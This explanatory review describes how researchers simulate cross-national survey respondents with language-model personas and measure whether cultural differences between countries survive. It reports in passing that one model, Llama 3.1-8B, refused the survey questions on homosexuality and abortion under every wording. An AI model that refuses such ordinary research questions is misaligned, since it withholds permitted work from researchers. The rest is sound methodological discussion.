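# Simulating public opinion across cultures with language-model agents

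## Surveys, language models and simulated respondents

A simulated public is a set of copies of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, each speaking as a different person. Researchers give each copy a description of a person (a country, an age, a religion, perhaps some values), ask it survey questions, and add up the answers as they would people's. In some studies the copies also read one another's messages before they answer again. Part of the attraction is money, since cross-national surveys face rising costs and falling response rates, as Wang notes in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026). A survey also measures opinion at only one moment, whereas a simulation can run for many rounds and be repeated with one thing changed.

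Researchers usually call the description a persona. An agent is one running copy of the model with its own persona and, in some simulations, its own memory. The model that produces the agent's words is called the backbone model, and hundreds of agents can share one. An agent is a simulated respondent when researchers treat its survey answers as those of a person, and a set of simulated respondents is called a silicon or synthetic sample.

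### What a cross-national survey measures

Most of this work compares simulated answers with human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of social, political, religious and moral values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and it has since run in more than 120 societies. Simulation studies mostly use its seventh wave, conducted from 2017 to 2022. Together, that wave and the European Values Study surveyed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European study's *new dataset versions*.

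Each national team interviews a random sample of adults living in private households, whatever their nationality or language. The rules require an effective sample size of 1,200 in most countries, 1,000 where the population is under two million, and at least 1,500 in large and varied countries such as China or Brazil. The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. A World Values Survey note on sampling gives a margin of error of up to 2.83 percentage points either way for 1,200 adults. The margin for the gap between two such countries is about four points. A simulation that differs from a country's survey result by two points on one question is therefore not clearly wrong.

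The World Values Survey's national teams reach people in different ways. According to the survey, Gallup Korea divided South Korea into eight regions and sampled in two stages. New Zealand's team took names from the electoral roll and mailed out questionnaires, according to the survey's sample design. Most countries relied on face-to-face interviews. People may well answer questions about religion or abortion differently to an interviewer than on a form, and in the data that would look like a difference between countries.

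Answer scales vary too, even within one interview. The World Values Survey questionnaire offers two options on trust (most people can be trusted, or one needs to be very careful), four on happiness and ten on life satisfaction. The direction of the scale also changes. On the happiness question 1 means "very happy", while on the life-satisfaction question it means "completely dissatisfied". Wang notes that in human surveys a minority of people answer a reversed question as though its direction had not changed. A language model given only a range of digits has to guess the scale's direction.

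Translation adds a further difficulty. The WVS supplies its master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Teams sometimes have to change a word to preserve a question's meaning. For example, they are instructed to replace "churches" in the question about confidence with the local term, such as "mosque" or "temple". Even a good translation can shift a scale slightly, because "rather happy" has no exact counterpart in many languages.

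Response style is a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the question. Some people tend to agree, some pick the extremes, and some keep to the middle. Suppose two countries are equally content, but people in one find it immodest to claim a 9 or a 10 and say 8 instead. That country's average will be lower although its people are no less satisfied. Survey methodologists speak of measurement equivalence when a given number means the same thing in both places. Wang applies the same condition to models, arguing that it is a mistake to compare a model's average with that of human respondents if a 7 means something different in each.

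### The two dimensions of the cultural map

Researchers need a way to summarize roughly 290 answers per person, and many use the cultural map devised by Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel. The map places each country on two scales. The vertical scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, where these matter less and people more readily accept divorce or abortion. The horizontal scale runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which go with well-being, trust, tolerance of minorities and political participation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first dimension as the weight of religious doctrine in a society and the second as people's independence from kinship obligations in planning their lives. It adds that countries'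 positions relative to one another are very stable, while prosperity and education tend to move all countries toward secular-rational and self-expression values.

Ten survey items produce the map. As Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, list them, they cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is, national pride, and two short indices: one of post-materialism (roughly, ranking freedom and participation above order and prices), the other of autonomy as against obedience in raising children. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation. Analysts first standardise the ten answers, so that a two-point scale and a ten-point scale count alike. Principal component analysis then finds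 the weighted sum of the answers along which respondents differ most, and a second sum uncorrelated with the first. After rotating these two axes to make them easier to interpret, the analysts average each country's respondents, using survey weights. A last step stretches the scores to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

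Distances on the map are straight-line distances. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the map to locate models among countries. On that version, Finland and Jordan are toward opposite corners, about four units apart.

Inglehart and Welzel report that the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in these ten indicators. That figure describes national averages, so neighbours in one town can still differ widely on both dimensions. Two countries with the same scores can also disagree about much that the ten items leave out. For these reasons, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the dimensions only as high-level anchors. Simulation builders still find them convenient because they reduce a long questionnaire to an instruction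 short enough for a prompt. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used the ten answers to compute a position for each of about 1,200 real WVS respondents, rated it high, medium or low on each dimension, and wrote the two ratings into the agent's persona.

### From language model to simulated respondent

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, "bananas" is more likely after "Can you eat" than after "Can you come". The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the pick is partly random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

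Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In post-training, developers typically show the model examples of good replies, then have people compare pairs of its outputs and adjust the model toward the outputs those people prefer. This makes the model useful, but it also changes the opinions the model expresses. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, whose developers had used such human feedback, sat much further toward the secular pole than the earlier GPT-3, and they tentatively suggest that the raters' own cultural leanings contributed. Post-training can also produce refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models and could not place one of them, Llama 3.1-8B, on the map because it declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion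 under every wording.

A persona prompt changes the text that comes before the answer without retraining the model. Its description of a person makes some continuations more likely, just as the word "eat" makes "bananas" more likely to follow. If the training text linked that kind of person with certain opinions, the answer shifts toward those opinions.

The idea of building a sample this way goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who coined the term "silicon sampling". They took real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and turned each one's record into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and the like. GPT-3 then completed a sentence of the form "In 2016, I voted for". The reasoning fits in one line, where V is a vote and B a backstory:

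P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories

A language model's own distribution of backstories, P(B), is skewed because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the backstories of respondents to a nationally representative survey. Their method still assumes that the model correctly estimates P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, and most later disputes are about whether it does.

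GPT-3 did rather well for the United States. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% among the survey's participants. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, against 47.7% in the survey, and 47.2% in 2020, against 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after its training text ended. The simulated vote matched the participant's own in 85% to 89% of cases, but among pure independents agreement fell to between 53% and 62%, little better than chance. That pattern deserves some suspicion, since the backstories included party and ideology, which nearly settle an American's vote. Later work that Wang reviews found that demographic details added little once the prompt contained politics. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate particular individuals, and they tested only the United States.

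### One respondent, from record to country total

Rosa, an invented WVS participant, is a 52-year-old market trader in Peru, married and Catholic, with a secondary education. The data file records her as a row of numbers that begins with 604, the code for Peru, and includes her answers. Asked whether "men make better political leaders than women do", she chose 3, "disagree", on a four-point scale.

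To build a persona, a researcher turns survey codes into sentences such as "I live in Peru", "I am female" and "I am 52 years old". Wang's study used twenty such variables. It also tried a version that describes the same person in the third person and asks how she would respond. Tao and colleagues told the model only that it was an average person born and living in a given country, which yields one typical respondent per country. Atif and colleagues supplied value ratings along with the demographics. These choices change what a good result means. If the persona contains only demographics, a matching answer suggests that the model has picked up something about how such people think, but if it also contains the person's values, a match shows mainly that the model can follow a description.

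The researcher now adds the question and the four options, and asks the model for a single number. Suppose the model gives "strongly agree" a probability of 5%, "agree" 20%, "disagree" 50% and "strongly disagree" 25%. Simulated Rosa will most often say 3, but in one run in five she will say 2. The real Rosa could also have said that she did not know, an answer that interviewers record but never read out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, removed such options from their questions, so their agents always give an opinion. Language also matters. Rosa probably gave her interview in Spanish, whereas Wang's prompts were all in English. Zhang and colleagues assign each agent a native language based on its country.

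To estimate the country total, the researcher repeats this for every Peruvian persona and calculates the share choosing each option. Zhang and colleagues instead have each agent give its whole set of probabilities, then average these. If a second agent, Jorge, has 15%, 40%, 35% and 10%, the average for him and Rosa is 10%, 30%, 42.5% and 17.5%. The researcher compares the total with the real Peruvian percentages. The researcher can also compare Rosa's simulated answer with the one in her row, which is a harder test because errors about individuals may cancel out in the total. A simulation can therefore match the national percentages even if it gets most individuals' answers wrong.

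Small changes in wording can change these results. Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten map questions to models with no country in the prompt and varied only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly to combative. Mistral-7B moved by 2.41 map units, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. A map position from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it with other wordings.

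### Three kinds of contact

Everything so far describes the solo condition, in which each agent answers without seeing any other agent's words. Wang, Argyle and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues all worked this way.

The simulation by Zhang and colleagues resembles a small social network. After a first vote, agents spend twenty rounds reading recommended posts, writing their own and voting again. When the researchers switch off what they call cross-cultural communication, the rounds continue, but agents read only posts by agents from their own simulated country. The "without communication" baseline therefore still includes within-country contact, and readers who mistake it for the solo condition will misjudge the effect of the foreign posts.

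In cross-country contact, agents read posts by, or talk to, agents from other simulated countries. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the recommendation system delivers the posts in translation. Atif and colleagues instead paired agents from different cultural backgrounds for private conversations of about fifteen turns, and each agent carried a summary of its past conversations into the next one. Isolating the effect of foreign contact requires a comparison with within-country contact, because a comparison with solo answers would also capture the effect of having any contact at all.

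The first question is whether simulated respondents, before they interact, vary as real people do, both in within-country spread (how widely people in one country differ) and in between-country divergence (how far apart the countries' answers lie). A simulation can flatten these differences or exaggerate the gaps between countries. The second question is how interaction changes this variation. That depends partly on the first, because agents that start out nearly alike can't converge much further. The effect of interaction is also harder to check against people. A survey such as the WVS records opinions at one point in time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that round-by-round records of how real opinions change on questions like theirs are scarce.

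## How to measure whether cultural differences survive

Suppose 80% of people in country A and 40% of people in country B support a policy. One simulation, Flat, predicts 60% support in both countries. Another, Stretched, predicts 100% in A and 20% in B. Both are off by 20 percentage points in each country, so a researcher who looks only at the average error will rate them equally good. But Flat erases the 40-point gap between the countries, and Stretched doubles it.

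Accuracy within each country is therefore separate from how well a simulation preserves the differences between countries. A simulation that matches every country exactly must also match the gaps, but if it has some error, the accuracy of the gaps depends on whether the errors in different countries are in the same direction. A third simulation, Shifted, reports 60% in A and 20% in B. It is also 20 points off in each country, but its gap is exactly right.

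Something like Shifted turned up when Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, compared simulated age groups with a European survey. French respondents aged 18 to 34 averaged 5.05 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, and those aged 65 or older averaged 4.06. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 4.34 and 3.40. It made both groups about 0.7 points less lonely than they are, and the two errors nearly cancelled, so its age gap was wrong by only 0.06. (A few of its answers for older people were unusable, so the exact figure is a little shaky.)

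### Four measures of error and spread

Most studies measure how far a country's simulated answers lie from its real ones. Take a question with K answer options, and let pₖ be the real share of people choosing option k and sₖ the simulated share. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the differences, averages them and takes the root:

RMSE = √[ (1/K) × Σ (pₖ − sₖ)² ]

Zhang and colleagues use RMSE to check their simulated society against surveys, averaging the squared errors over countries and rounds before taking the root. The largest possible RMSE for a question with K options is √(2/K), which is 1 for two options but about 0.71 for four, so values for questions with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable. In the example, RMSE is 0.20 in each country for Flat, Stretched and Shifted.

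Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, mₖ = (pₖ + sₖ)/2:

JSD(p, s) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ sₖ log₂(sₖ/mₖ)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. If a fair coin toss decides whether an answer is drawn from the survey or the simulation, JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives about which one it came from. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − JSD as its accuracy score for each of 59 countries.

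JSD weights errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Reporting 60% where the truth is 80% gives a JSD of 0.035, while reporting 100% gives 0.108. Averaged over the two countries, Flat's JSD is 0.032 and Stretched's is 0.071. A researcher choosing between them by JSD would pick Flat, the simulation in which the countries no longer differ.

Neither RMSE nor JSD takes account of the order of the options. Say that real answers split evenly over "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", 25% each. A simulation that moves 20 points from "strongly agree" to "agree" gets the same RMSE and the same JSD as one that moves them to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein-1 distance separates the two cases. It is the smallest total amount of moving, share times number of steps, that turns one distribution into the other:

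W₁ = Σ | (p₁ + … + pₖ) − (s₁ + … + sₖ) |, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

Moving 20% of people by one step gives a W₁ of 0.2, and moving them three steps gives 0.6. With only two options, W₁ is the difference in support, so it is 0.20 for all three simulations in the example.

The fourth measure, the standard-deviation ratio, leaves accuracy aside and compares spread:

σ ratio = σ(simulated) / σ(human)

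A ratio of 0.5 means that the simulation has half the spread of the survey. What the ratio measures depends on the data used to compute it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) uses individual answers to one question in one country, so its ratio measures within-country spread. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measures between-country divergence, using the averages of 90 societies.

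The two versions can give opposite results. If support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, Flat's within-country ratio is 1.0 in B and 1.22 in A, so opinions within each country vary at least as much as in the survey. Its ratio for national averages, however, is 0. In Stretched, the ratio for national averages is 2, but the within-country ratio in A is 0 because everyone there agrees. A paper that reports "lost diversity" therefore has to specify whether the loss is within countries or between them.

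### Cultural Divergence Preservation

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a score for the between-country part that uses whole answer distributions. For each question they average the countries' distributions, giving every country equal weight whatever its sample size. They call the result the centroid. Cultural Divergence (CD) is the mean JSD between each country and the centroid, over all countries c and questions q:

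CD = average over c and q of JSD(country c's answers to q, centroid for q)

Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) compares the simulation with the survey:

CDP = CD(simulated) / CD(human) × 100%

A CDP below 100% means the simulation has flattened the differences between countries, and one above 100% means it has exaggerated them. CDP uses JSD, as the usual error score does, but compares different pairs of distributions. For Kenya, the usual score compares the simulated answers with the real ones, while CD compares Kenya's answers with the average across all the countries, separately in the simulation and in the survey.

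In the example, the real centroid is 60% support. Country A lies 0.0349 from it and country B 0.0290, so the human CD is 0.0320. In Flat, both countries are on the centroid, so the CD is 0 and the CDP is 0%. In Stretched, the centroid is also 60%, but the countries lie 0.2365 and 0.1245 from it, so the CD is 0.1805 and the CDP is about 565%. The table also includes Swapped, in which A and B exchange their real figures.

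| Simulation | Support in A, B | RMSE and W₁ | Mean JSD | Gap, A minus B | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 80%, 40% | – | – | 40 points | 100% |
| Flat | 60%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0 | 0% |
| Stretched | 100%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.071 | 80 points | 565% |
| Shifted | 60%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.035 | 40 points | 100% |
| Swapped | 40%, 80% | 0.40 | 0.125 | −40 points | 100% |

Doubling a gap multiplies the score by more than five. For moderate gaps, JSD grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a doubled gap gives about four times the divergence. The rest of the increase comes from JSD rising more steeply near 100%. CDP is therefore not the percentage of the gap that remains. A simulation that reported 100% and 60% would keep the gap at exactly 40 points and still score about 224%.

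### Erasing real differences on purpose

To test the score, Chae and colleagues took real survey distributions and changed the differences between countries by a known amount. For each country and question:

new share = centroid share + γ × (country's share − centroid share)

With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 every country matches the average, and with γ above 1 the differences between countries grow. Any negative shares this produced were set to zero, and the shares were then rescaled. The human data came from six World Values Survey questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, and from a 50-item Big Five personality test in Argentina, Australia and India.

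CDP fell steadily as differences were shrunk and rose when they were enlarged. On the values questions, shrinking every difference by a fifth left 62% of the human divergence, shrinking them by two fifths left 34%, and enlarging them by half gave 254%. These figures are roughly the square of the scaling factor (0.8² is 0.64), so a CDP of 25% corresponds to gaps about half their real size, provided all gaps have shrunk evenly.

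Replacing all six countries with their average hardly changed the ordinary error score. The result had a JSD of only 0.022 from the real data, while the median for the language-model simulations in the same study was 0.235, more than ten times as large. On the personality test, the error from this replacement was 2.3% of the typical simulation error. At least on these questions, real countries differ from one another much less than simulations differ from real countries, so an average error score consists almost entirely of mistakes other than lost cultural differences. The best simulation in the study had a JSD of 0.085 on the values questions, almost four times the JSD from using the six-country average for every country.

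da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, ran essentially that comparison on other data. They divided World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and scored simulations on four questions by Wasserstein distance. Their baseline gave every group the same average distribution. It matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of model, question and way of eliciting answers. The baseline had an advantage, since it was built from the human answers. Still, an accuracy of 0.83 out of 1, the median for the models, looks much less impressive when a table with no group differences in it scores 0.85 to 0.92.

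### An audit of three ways to write a persona

Chae and colleagues then applied CDP to real simulations from four fairly small models with public weights: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and the much older Llama-2-13B. Each model simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three persona methods.

Cultural Prompting uses Tao and colleagues' persona of an average person and specifies only the country. The PersonaHub-inspired method takes a one-line description from a large public collection, assigns it to the country, and has a model expand it into a character with a name, a history and a personality. The DeepPersona-inspired method fills in a long form with attributes from a fixed list, including occupation, income, personality traits, core values, religion, political leaning and media habits. All prompts were in English.

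Each cell of the next table gives the mean JSD from the human answers (lower is better), followed by the CDP, for the six values questions.

| Model | Country name only | PersonaHub-inspired | DeepPersona-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.402, 289% | 0.331, 99% | 0.339, 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.297, 461% | 0.181, 68% | 0.133, 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.247, 439% | 0.123, 61% | 0.085, 27% |
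| Llama-2-13B | 0.251, 184% | 0.189, 44% | 0.224, 14% |

The DeepPersona-inspired method had the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven of the eight pairings of model and survey and the lowest JSD in six, so it was the best of the three methods by the usual standards. But it also reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight, keeping only 14% to 59% of the human divergence. The PersonaHub-inspired method kept 44% to 99%. Naming only the country exaggerated the differences, producing 184% to 501% of the human divergence.

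Across 2,000 resamplings of the respondents, the flattening under the DeepPersona-inspired method was statistically clear in seven of the eight pairings, the exception being Llama-2-13B on the personality test. Two further runs with different random seeds gave almost the same range, 14% to 60%. Applying the survey's own weights changed the human CD by less than 1%. Chance differences between small samples add a little false divergence to groups of 300, so the true flattening is, if anything, slightly worse.

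A simulation can score well on CDP and still give inaccurate answers. Gemma's simulation scored 99% because its answers diverged between countries by almost exactly the right amount, but those answers were among the furthest from the human ones in the table. Chae and colleagues say that CDP should not be used as a general measure of quality.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the flattening may come partly from how the DeepPersona-inspired method sampled traits. It drew them from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German were equally likely to get any given religion or political leaning. The personas were detailed but didn't reflect how the countries differ. The audit therefore doesn't show that detailed personas in general flatten differences between countries. Personas built from real respondents would carry over each country's mix of religions and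 opinions, and could score quite differently.

The design probably also contributed to the high scores for naming only the country. All 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt, so their answers could differ only through random sampling, and a model that gives one option a very high probability will pick it nearly every time. If two countries' answers each cluster on a different option, they hardly overlap, and JSD is near its maximum whether the options are 7 and 8 or 1 and 10. A high CDP can therefore come from a loss of within-country spread as well as from exaggerated gaps between national averages. Reporting the within-country standard-deviation ratio alongside CDP would help distinguish the two causes.

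*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in answers that group membership explains. The same caution applies to this measure. In the two-country example, with equally many people in each country, country explains 17% of the variation in the survey, 0% in Flat and 67% in Stretched. Chen and colleagues subtract the human share from the model's. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for probabilities on World Values Survey questions, its overall answers were close to the human distribution, with a JSD of 0.037. But in the median case, a group trait such as country explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation than it does among people.

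### Whether the right countries differ

Swapped has a CDP of 100% even though it reverses the two countries. JSD has no sign, so a country counts as equally divergent on either side of the centroid. Chae and colleagues list this as the score's main limitation. In a two-country example, the large error in each country reveals the swap. But with many countries and the large errors that are normal in this field, a mix-up among some of the countries could easily go unnoticed.

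Wang found that changing only the answer format could switch a model's ranking of countries from the right order to the reverse.

da Silva and colleagues add a check on the pattern. They measure the distance between every pair of groups, once in the survey and once in the simulation, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A value near 1 means that the groups that are alike in reality are also alike in the simulation. The median over their 164 combinations was 0.06. Some models even produced more difference between groups than the survey, but mostly between the wrong groups. This check catches a shuffle, though it would miss a perfect mirror image. If a model reads a whole scale backwards, every pair of countries stays exactly as far apart as before.

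A plain correlation between simulated and real national averages does depend on the direction of the differences between countries. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports correlations for the 27 EU member states, where the best model, Claude, reached 0.63 and 0.65 on two of the outcomes. On one of them, Claude's answers were too low overall. A correlation is unaffected by that kind of error or by the overall size of the gaps between countries, so Stretched and Shifted both correlate perfectly with the survey.

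No single number measures level, size and direction, and some studies now report them separately. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations. The models' estimates varied between societies 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. The correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies, averaged over situations, was only 0.23 to 0.33. The estimated differences were thus too small, and their pattern across societies largely failed to match the survey's. Correcting for the survey's sampling noise changed neither finding much.

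Jian and colleagues measure how evenly accuracy is distributed across countries by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by their mean. A model that is equally bad everywhere gets a perfect score on this index, so they also report average accuracy. For agents that work together, *Beyond Alignment* (2026) compares the value diversity of the whole group with a human baseline.

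### The age and make-up of the human reference

To calculate CDP, researchers divide by a human CD. They can reuse the same human CD for any number of models and prompts, but they must recompute it when the countries, questions or answer scales change. A CDP of 60% across six countries is not equivalent to 60% across sixty.

The reference also mixes cultural differences with differences in when and how people were surveyed. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, national teams collected answers in the United States in April and May 2017, in Australia in 2018, in Kenya in 2021 and in India in the summer of 2023. Some of the measured divergence between these countries may come from the six years between the first and last interviews, and some may come from the different interview methods. A simulation that left out those effects would score below 100% even if it preserved every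 cultural difference.

Real differences between countries also change over time. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tracked 40 World Values Survey questions from 1981 to 2022, measuring divergence as the standard deviation of national averages. Countries moved apart on 27 of them. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Abortion, one of the six values questions in the CDP audit, was among the seven questions with the strongest divergence. If countries have continued to move apart since their last interviews, a simulation that scores 100% against the old data understates current differences.

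How much this matters for current studies is unclear. Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence increased most clearly in the first five waves and then levelled off on the most affected questions, so the total may not have shifted much in a few years. Researchers will be able to check this by recomputing the human CD with data from the survey's eighth wave, which began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

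## What separately questioned agents get right about countries

On many survey questions, language models that answer as people from different countries put those countries in roughly the right order. They are worse at reproducing the size of the gaps between countries, and much worse at predicting what any one person said. This is already true in the solo condition, before any agent reads what another has written.

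### Naming a country

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early large comparison of one model's answers with those of many national populations. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers put these questions to a chat model from Anthropic and recorded the probability it gave each option. A country's score was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of JSD) between those probabilities and the shares of its people choosing each option, averaged over the questions.

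With no country in the prompt, the model's answers came closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far more one-sided than people's. When the choice was between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

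The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, using six countries. On average, its answers became most similar to those of people in the country named, but some individual answers were still far off. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% with no country in the prompt and 73.9% with Russia in the prompt. About 31% of Russians chose that answer, so the model went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. With Russia in the prompt, it also gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42% of Russians chose it. In its written justification, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

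Newer models' answers still change a good deal when a prompt names a country, but much of the change doesn't bring them closer to survey results. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 101 World Values Survey questions for thirteen countries. Telling a model to answer as a person from the country closed 6% to 16% of the distance between its default answers and the survey. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer worked better for three of the four models, closing up to 21%. Each model gave one answer per question and prompt, and a single answer can't match a divided population, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't close the whole distance. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in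 institutions remained difficult.

### Adding and removing parts of a persona

These experiments show that a country's name changes the answers, but not how much it contributes alongside the other details in a persona. Wang set out to measure that contribution. The human data came from Round 11 of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang used 42 of its questions, on topics such as trust, immigration, health, religion and life satisfaction, and drew 685 respondents from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered as each of these people.

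The main measure is the correlation, calculated separately for each question, between the 30 simulated country averages and the 30 real ones. A score of 1 means the two sets of averages lie exactly on a rising line when plotted against each other, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative score means the simulation tends to reverse the ranking. Sampling noise hardly limits the score, since two random halves of the human sample correlate at 0.98.

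With the full profile of twenty variables, the median correlation over the 42 questions was 0.44 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. Qwen reached 0.82 on trust in the police and exceeded 0.7 on nine questions. Pooling all countries and questions also gives 0.82, but that figure is misleading because some questions use a scale of 0 to 10 and others 1 to 4. A model that could not distinguish between countries would still get a high correlation by giving higher numbers on the longer scales.

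Wang then grouped the profile into blocks, such as political identity, household composition, or the combination of education, work and income. One set of runs added a single block to a minimal persona, and another removed a single block from the full one. Running both matters because a block may look useless when removed only because the rest of the profile already implies it.

| Information in Qwen's persona | Median correlation with real country averages |
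|---|---|
| Gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, year of birth and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Full profile without region | 0.42 |
| Full profile without region or country | 0.34 |

Adding the country's name to the persona raised the median correlation from zero to 0.52, far more than any other block of persona details did. Adding political identity to a persona that already had a country lowered the correlation, and so did adding education, work and income. Two identical runs differed by about 0.06 on a typical question, so small differences in the table mean little.

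In the table, the country name appears to matter less in a full profile, for two reasons. First, the other facts partly reveal the country, because national samples differ in their mix of schooling, work and marital status. A text classifier that read the full profiles without the country sentence identified the right country 29% of the time, against 3% by chance. Second, the name improved the ranking on most questions but worsened it on a minority, and the two effects partly cancel in the overall median. On the 29 questions whose numbers run in the expected direction, the median was 0.56 with the name and 0.40 without it.

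In a further test, every respondent's profile named the wrong country but was otherwise unchanged. The median on those 29 questions fell to 0.34, below the 0.40 for profiles with no country, so the model did respond to the particular country named.

The swapped personas scored hardly better against the countries on their labels than against their real ones, and the difference was well within chance. If the country name settled the answer by itself, simulated Danes labelled as Poles should have ranked where Poles do. Wang concludes that the name works as a country-level assumption that personal details do not revise. The swap suggests that this is a little too simple for full profiles, where a false name and true details point to different countries and the model matches neither very well.

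### Scales without words

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The worst was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82.

That question has a five-point scale on which 1 means "agree strongly". Survey respondents see a card with the labels, but Wang's main prompts gave only the range, "1-5", for this and 38 other questions. Someone who guessed that a higher number meant more agreement would give 4s and 5s to the most tolerant countries, where real respondents mostly chose 1 or 2. The more accurately they judged each country's tolerance, the more completely they would reverse the ranking.

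Thirteen of the 42 questions have scales whose numbers run against the direction of the question, and these questions produced ten of the eleven reversed rankings. To test the explanation, Wang ran 22 questions in four versions, with and without the country's name and with and without words at the ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country's name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reverse-numbered ones. When the ends were worded, adding the name improved the ranking on all the ordinary questions and on eight of the ten reverse-numbered ones in the main analysis, which left out two more because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. The pattern was much the same with Llama.

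For the full profile, putting the ends of the scale into words raised Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions from 0.32 to 0.65, a larger gain than most changes to a persona achieve. Qwen had evidently already linked the countries with roughly the right attitudes but put them at the wrong end of the scale. The main results therefore understate what these two models can do with a properly worded question. Published studies also present their scales in different ways, and Wang suggests that this explains some of the disagreement between them.

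### Ranking countries without representing their people

The models were far worse at predicting individuals. Within each country, Wang correlated the simulated answers with those of the actual respondents. The median correlation did not exceed 0.028 for any combination of model and prompt, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation between people. A simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached 0.210. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, which learned from the survey's own answers while the models did not, but the regression's result shows that the personas contained usable information about people's opinions. Worded endpoints raised the correlation here too, but only from 0.010 to 0.079.

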